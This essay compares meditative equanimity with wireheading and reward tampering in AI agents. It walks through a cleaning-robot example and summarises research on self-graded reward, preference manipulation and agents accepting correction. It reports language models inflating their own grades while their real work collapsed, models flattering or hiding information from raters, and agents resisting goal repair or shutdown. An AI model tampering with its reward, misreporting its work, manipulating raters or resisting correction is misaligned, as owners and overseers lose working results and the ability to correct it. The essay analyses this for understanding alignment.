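The hedonist's defence of people who raise their own happiness directly doesn't extend to a cleaning robot that sets its reward counter to ten. Unless the robot feels something, the higher number makes nobody better off, and the owner still has dirty rooms. But a robot could also change its reward system in ways that get more rooms clean, and these changes are the closest parallel to what defenders of awakening believe meditation does.

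### Removing an alarm

Suppose an alarm interrupts the robot whenever dirt appears anywhere in the house. The robot spends much of the day driving back and forth, and by evening eight of the ten rooms are clean, as in plan A. Under plan C, the robot removes the alarm. It still sees dirt when it enters a room, but nothing interrupts its work, and nine rooms end up clean.

Plan D also removes the alarm, but this time the alarm marked dirty rooms on the robot's map. Without it, the robot drives past the mess, and the map shows ten clean rooms when only five are clean.

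| Plan | Reading afterwards | Rooms really clean |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep the alarm | 8 | 8 |
| C: remove the interruptions | 9 | 9 |
| D: remove the interruptions and the ability to notice dirt | 10 | 5 |

A robot that judges each plan by its present measure accepts C, because nine is more than eight, and rejects D, provided it counts the rooms that are actually clean. If it counts clean rooms on the map instead, D looks best. Sotala expects meditation to work like plan C, but the case of the retired doctor who didn't notice his own stress looks more like plan D.

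The robot also has to predict correctly which plan it will carry out, which may be hard because both begin by deleting the same alarm. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to carrying out plan C. It expects 9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) clean rooms if it deletes the alarm and eight if it doesn't, so it should delete the alarm only if *p* is above 0.75. A robot that is 80 per cent sure expects 8.2 clean rooms and deletes the alarm. If its confidence is well calibrated, it ends up with only five clean rooms 20 per cent of the time.

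A trial would help. A robot that gives the two outcomes equal odds expects to lose one clean room on the day of the trial. If the trial goes well, it gains a room every day afterwards, so on average it makes up the loss in two days. But the robot can't judge the trial by its map, which shows nine rooms after the good outcome and ten after the bad one, so the owner has to walk round the house and look.

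Everitt and colleagues' proof about realistic agents assumes that the agents predict correctly. They also mention a stricter design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Such a proof is only as good as the machine's description of itself and its surroundings, so a robot that didn't know what its alarm was for could prove the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues also warn that exploring usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may edit itself to stop exploring, and would then no longer run trials.

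### Rewards that an agent can do without

An alarm can affect a robot by giving it information or by making some of its actions more rewarding than others. Plan D went wrong because the robot lost information. If an alarm only adjusts the reward, designers can sometimes remove it without changing what the robot ought to do, and a theorem gives the conditions under which this works.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved it in 1999. They were studying reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise wait a long time for its first success. Suppose Φ(*s*) is a number for how promising a state *s* looks, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the designers add

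*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to its ordinary reward. Say that Φ is 0 at the robot's charging dock and 5 in the corridor that leads to the dirty rooms, with γ = 0.9. Moving from the dock to the corridor earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Moving back costs 5, which counts as 4.5 because it happens one step later. The round trip earns nothing, so the robot can't profit by pacing up and down.

The same cancellation happens over a whole lifetime. When the extra rewards are added up, with each later step discounted by γ, every Φ except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

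Σ γᵗ[γΦ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ)] = −Φ(*s*₀)

The total extra reward depends only on where the robot starts, as long as the robot runs forever and Φ stays within limits, or Φ is zero wherever a task ends. Every plan from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan without the extra reward is still the best plan with it. A robot that hasn't finished learning may learn more slowly once the extra reward is removed.

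Extra rewards of other kinds are riskier. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng and his colleagues proved that any extra reward that doesn't have their form will change the best plan in some environment.

Craving can look like a shaping reward because it adds a little relief for each step towards something a person wants and a pang for each step away. If craving does nothing else, a person could lose it and still have the same reasons to act, though they might learn new skills more slowly. The meditator in *Enlightenment AMA* who lost most of his desire and kept his motivation would be consistent with this.

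But it fails as a theory of craving. Sotala's dental patient stays at home because of his craving, so craving changes which plan he follows, but a term of Ng's form can't change which plan is best. The pangs don't reliably cancel out either. Someone can long for a lost friend for thirty years with nothing to offset the pain. The theorem also concerns the best possible plan, which people rarely find, and no evidence in the dispute suggests that the brain computes anything like Φ. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that, in at least one kind of agent, a motivating signal can be removed without changing what the agent should do.

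### An owner's wishes, before and after

People mostly get to decide what their own lives are for, so a person's own aims seemed the fairest standard for whether he has wireheaded. But a robot's owner bought it to clean her rooms. Even if the robot would approve of plan D both before and after carrying it out, she still has five dirty rooms. Someone who believed the robot could suffer might have a reason to remove a distressing alarm anyway, but the reason would be kindness, and removing the alarm wouldn't make the count correct.

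Comparing the robot's earlier and later measures can't show whether a change is wireheading. In plan B, where the robot fixes its measure at ten, the change scores badly on the old measure and well on the new one. The same is true when the owner repairs a measure that counts dark rooms as clean. Only plan B is wireheading, because it goes against what the owner wants.

Her wishes can change too, and an AI may be the cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. In its model, a person's "cognitive state" includes everything that affects how they evaluate things, such as beliefs and moods, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The paper discusses AI systems that alter people's preferences, not machines that alter their own rewards, but in both cases someone must choose which preferences to use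 in judging the change.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. As he is now, he rates this at −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further exposure at +100. Three exposures in a row therefore score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if each counts by his preferences at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what the system should do, five of which appear here:

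| Whose preferences count | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| His at the end | Converts him | Ignores what he wanted before |
| His at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he starts with |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve them |
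| All of them, each preferring the plan to doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing at all |

The first standard resembles that of Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, and the third resembles that of their realistic agent. The third standard protects Bob here, but it would also have kept him a conspiracy theorist if he had started out as one.

Judging by initial preferences can also make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate it if he became one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

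The fifth standard is the most cautious. Byrnes's example of being brainwashed into wanting paperclips fails it, because he would be horrified by the change beforehand. A meditator who tries a calmer state, returns to normal and still prefers the calmer one would pass. But the standard rules out so many changes that it could forbid treating a depressed man who sees no point in treatment.

Carroll and colleagues also observe that one can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. Suppose Bob hates exercise until somebody gets him started, and then he loves it. The figures could be exactly the same, yet most people would be pleased for him. The researchers doubt that any formula can replace a judgment about which influences are acceptable, though they find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help each other without one.

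An AI can raise its score by influencing the people who rate it, as well as by changing itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard training on human ratings resembles judging an AI by the preferences people have after it has acted, because raters compare answers after reading them. A model may then learn to win raters over by flattering them or hiding information.

### What reward does to a trained model

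All these models describe an agent that tries to maximize some number. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 LessWrong post *Reward is not the optimization target* that this can be a poor description of a program trained with rewards. In his example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that just led the agent to do so. Those computations were probably about rubbish and bins, so the agent may come to pursue tidiness rather than button presses.

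On this view, reward shapes an agent much as a breeder shapes dogs, and the agent needn't want reward the way an animal wants food. A breeder who keeps the friendliest puppies ends up with friendly dogs, even if the dogs don't know or care about the breeder's standards. If Turner is right, a trained robot that found a way to set its own reward to the maximum might decline, because it cares about clean rooms and can foresee that the change would make it stop cleaning them. It would then behave like the realistic agent, although nobody had built it as one.

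That is mildly reassuring, but trained models could still wirehead. Turner allows that some of them may come to value reward itself, and a model can learn to tamper with its reward without valuing reward. If it happens to tamper once during training and receives a high reward, training will reinforce the tampering as it would any other rewarded behavior, so what the model happens to try early on could matter a great deal.

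The human case is different because evolution and learning gave people feelings as well as habits. When a meditator says that pain has stopped bothering him, he is describing an experience. A language model's reward during training is a number in the trainer's program, and the model may never see that number. "Reward signal" can therefore mean at least three things: the number used in training, whatever the finished model pursues, and, in people, how good something feels. Anyone asking whether a model has wireheaded has to specify which of these it raised.

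### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting gave language models a simple way to control the reward used to train them. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference version.

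In the control condition, the model answered and received its true score as its reward. In the second, it also graded its answer between 0 and 1, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward, not from grading itself.

Each run lasted 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples. The training method made a model's output more likely when its reward was above the recent average and less likely when it was below.

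On the summary task, the Llama model that set its own reward soon gave itself about 0.95, close to the maximum, while its true score was around 0.05. In the control condition, the reward and the true score were both around 0.20.

The second condition makes the result harder to interpret, because models whose grades had no effect still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 for those that controlled their reward. So more than half of the exaggeration on summaries appeared without any incentive. On arithmetic and film reviews, which have clear right answers, models without the incentive either barely overrated their work or underrated it. Models with the incentive overrated their work on film reviews by about 0.20.

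Africa and Ting suggest that a model is more likely to choose a guaranteed high grade when the task is ambiguous and honest success is uncertain. The training method may also explain part of the collapse. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, a good summary gets no higher a grade than the average, so training no longer pushes the model to write better ones. The model did not always abandon its task, since Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

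Unsurprisingly, the models learned to give themselves high marks, since that was all the training rewarded. The experiment is useful because it separates this effect from ordinary overconfidence and shows how far the real work can deteriorate. It fits Turner's view reasonably well, since it shows that training strengthened generous grading but not that the models wanted reward.

The models were small, and giving oneself a high grade is about the simplest form of tampering. Larger models might resist it or do it less obviously. Africa and Ting recommend separating a model's grades from its reward, but they warn that this may not be enough, because a model that understands its situation could inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or use it.

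### Machines that hold their goals lightly

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by building AI systems that are less attached to their goals. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues argue that external rules and controls will fail once AI systems are much more intelligent than people. They propose building four Buddhist ideas into the systems instead. Mindfulness would mean monitoring the system's own processes for harmful new subgoals. Emptiness would mean treating every goal and belief as provisional. Non-duality would mean drawing no sharp line between the system's interests and everyone else's, and boundless care would mean trying to reduce the suffering of all beings.

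A dangerous AI has been compared to a climber so set on reaching the top of Everest that he steps over an injured person. A climber who was less attached to his goal would stop to help. This is close to Sotala's argument about craving, applied to machines.

Laukkonen and colleagues sketch emptiness mathematically with a number α that controls how much an agent relies on its prior expectations, in a framework where goals as well as beliefs take the form of expectations. If *p*(*s*) is how probable the agent thought *s* was beforehand, and *p*(*o* | *s*) is how likely its new observation would be if *s* were true, then its new belief is proportional to

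*p*(*o* | *s*) × *p*(*s*)^α

With α = 1 this is the ordinary rule for updating on evidence. A lower α makes the agent's earlier views count for less.

Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its owner wants it to keep cleaning, and then hears a voice telling it to stop. It believes it is four times as likely to hear this if she wants it to stop as if she wants it to continue. With α = 1, the odds that she wants it to continue fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, so it carries on. With α = 0.5, its earlier confidence first shrinks to odds of 3:1, and the voice then lowers them to 0.75:1, so it stops. The robot with α = 0.5 does better if the voice was the owner's, but holding its goal lightly only makes it easier to fool if the voice was a visitor's, playing a joke.

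A system that holds every value provisionally also holds its good values that way, including boundless care. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that emptiness and non-duality may not make a system benevolent by themselves, which is why they add care. But care can keep the system stable only if the system holds on to it more firmly than to its other goals, which means no longer treating all its goals alike. The module that monitors for bad subgoals has a similar problem, because it is another evaluator that could go wrong or that the system could alter.

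In a pilot test, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark, either unchanged or with added instructions based on the contemplative ideas. GPT-4o then scored the answers out of 100.

| Added instructions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Reflection on its own assumptions | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
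| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four ideas combined | 74.7 |

Emptiness, the idea closest to letting go of a goal, was the only one whose improvement wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.19). The scoring also favoured the treatment, because wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40 per cent of the marks and several of the prompts had asked for compassion or reflection. A blunt refusal to help someone cheat in an exam is safe, but it would lose marks for tone. The study didn't test a plain instruction to think carefully about harm, so the Buddhist content may have contributed little. The same model wrote and graded the answers, so the scores could reflect its bias towards certain styles of writing.

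The pilot shows that prompts can make a chatbot's answers to harmful requests kinder, at least as judged by the chatbot itself. It doesn't test whether a contemplative system would avoid changing its own reward. Laukkonen and colleagues present the pilot as a first demonstration and say that prompting falls short of what they hope for, a system whose understanding of the world makes it act well without being told.

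### Frustration and lost reward

Another way to connect machines with Buddhism is to ask what suffering would be in an agent that learns from rewards. In *Painful intelligence*, Hyvärinen (2022) uses AI as a model of the human mind and assumes that suffering comes mainly from frustration. An agent is frustrated when it fails to reach a goal or get a reward it wanted or expected.

In the simplest version, frustration is the amount by which the reward falls short of what the agent expected, or zero if it doesn't fall short. Suppose the robot cleans ten rooms on half of its days and six on the others, for reasons it can't foresee. It correctly expects an average of eight. On the bad days it falls two short, so its average frustration is one room a day. Learning more about its average won't reduce its frustration, because its expectation is already right. If this is a good model of suffering,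 seeing things accurately is not enough to end it.

The robot could lower its expectation to six rooms and never be frustrated again, but the expectation would be false and could lead to worse decisions. If offered a different routine that reliably gets seven rooms clean, the robot would switch because seven is more than six, and would then clean one fewer room a day on average. This looks like wireheading through beliefs. A meditator who found peace by expecting less from life than he would actually get would be making the same trade, though he might think it worthwhile.

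A better option would be to keep the accurate forecast and stop minding the shortfalls. But the robot also learns from shortfalls. If a wheel breaks and its usual routine now gets only four rooms clean, it needs the shortfalls to lower its expectation, or it will keep choosing that routine. An equanimous robot would have to keep the shortfall as information and lose only whatever turned it into suffering. If the shortfall is only a number the program uses for learning, it isn't clear that there is anything else to lose. Hyvärinen's comparison is meant to explain human suffering, and a robot that falls two rooms short need not feel anything.

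### Would an equanimous agent accept correction?

The owner may correct the robot by deducting points whenever it scratches the furniture. A robot that has weakened the link from evaluation to action may register the penalty correctly and still go on scratching. Similarly, Hafenbrack's volunteers were less inclined to make amends after meditating.

A repair to the robot's goal is harder. The robot that counts dark rooms as clean resists because it predicts that the repair would lower its score by its present measure. Equanimity about being corrected wouldn't change that prediction, so the robot could still interfere with the repair while calm.

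Doubt about whether its measure is right might change the robot's mind. Suppose the robot is trying to do what its owner wants and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its measure is wrong. It believes the owner would attempt a repair 90 per cent of the time if the measure were wrong and 10 per cent of the time if it were right. When she attempts one, the chance that the measure is wrong rises to 50 per cent. If a needed repair would gain six rooms and a mistaken one would lose two, accepting the repair would gain an average of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 rooms, so the robot lets her go ahead.

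A robot that began with only 1 per cent doubt would have about 8 per cent after seeing her attempt. Accepting correction would then lose it about 1.3 rooms on average, so it would resist. The two robots have the same goal and could be equally calm, but the one that accepts correction is less sure of itself.

Holding goals lightly could help, then, if it means taking seriously the possibility of being wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues intend this, and they warn of a dangerous period in which an AI surpasses people at many tasks but lacks the humility to ask for guidance. But they present their approach as an alternative to enforcing correction from outside, and they expect that a contemplative AI might not regard itself as the property of any company or state. If such an AI became confident that it cared about all beings better than its owners did, it would be like the robot with a 1 per cent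 doubt. It might be right, but its owners would have no way to correct it if it were wrong.

Everitt and colleagues point out that once a hedonistic agent has wireheaded by giving itself a perfect score, it may care only about surviving to enjoy it, which would make it hard to switch off. They also think it might not care whether it is switched off. It would then be easy to correct, but it would also have no interest in the task it was given.

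Designers could test which kind of calm they have produced. They could tell the agent about a repair that will lower its current score and see whether it interferes, then put dirt in a room it has finished cleaning and see whether it goes back. An agent that allows the repair and ignores the dirt has probably stopped caring about both its score and the cleaning.
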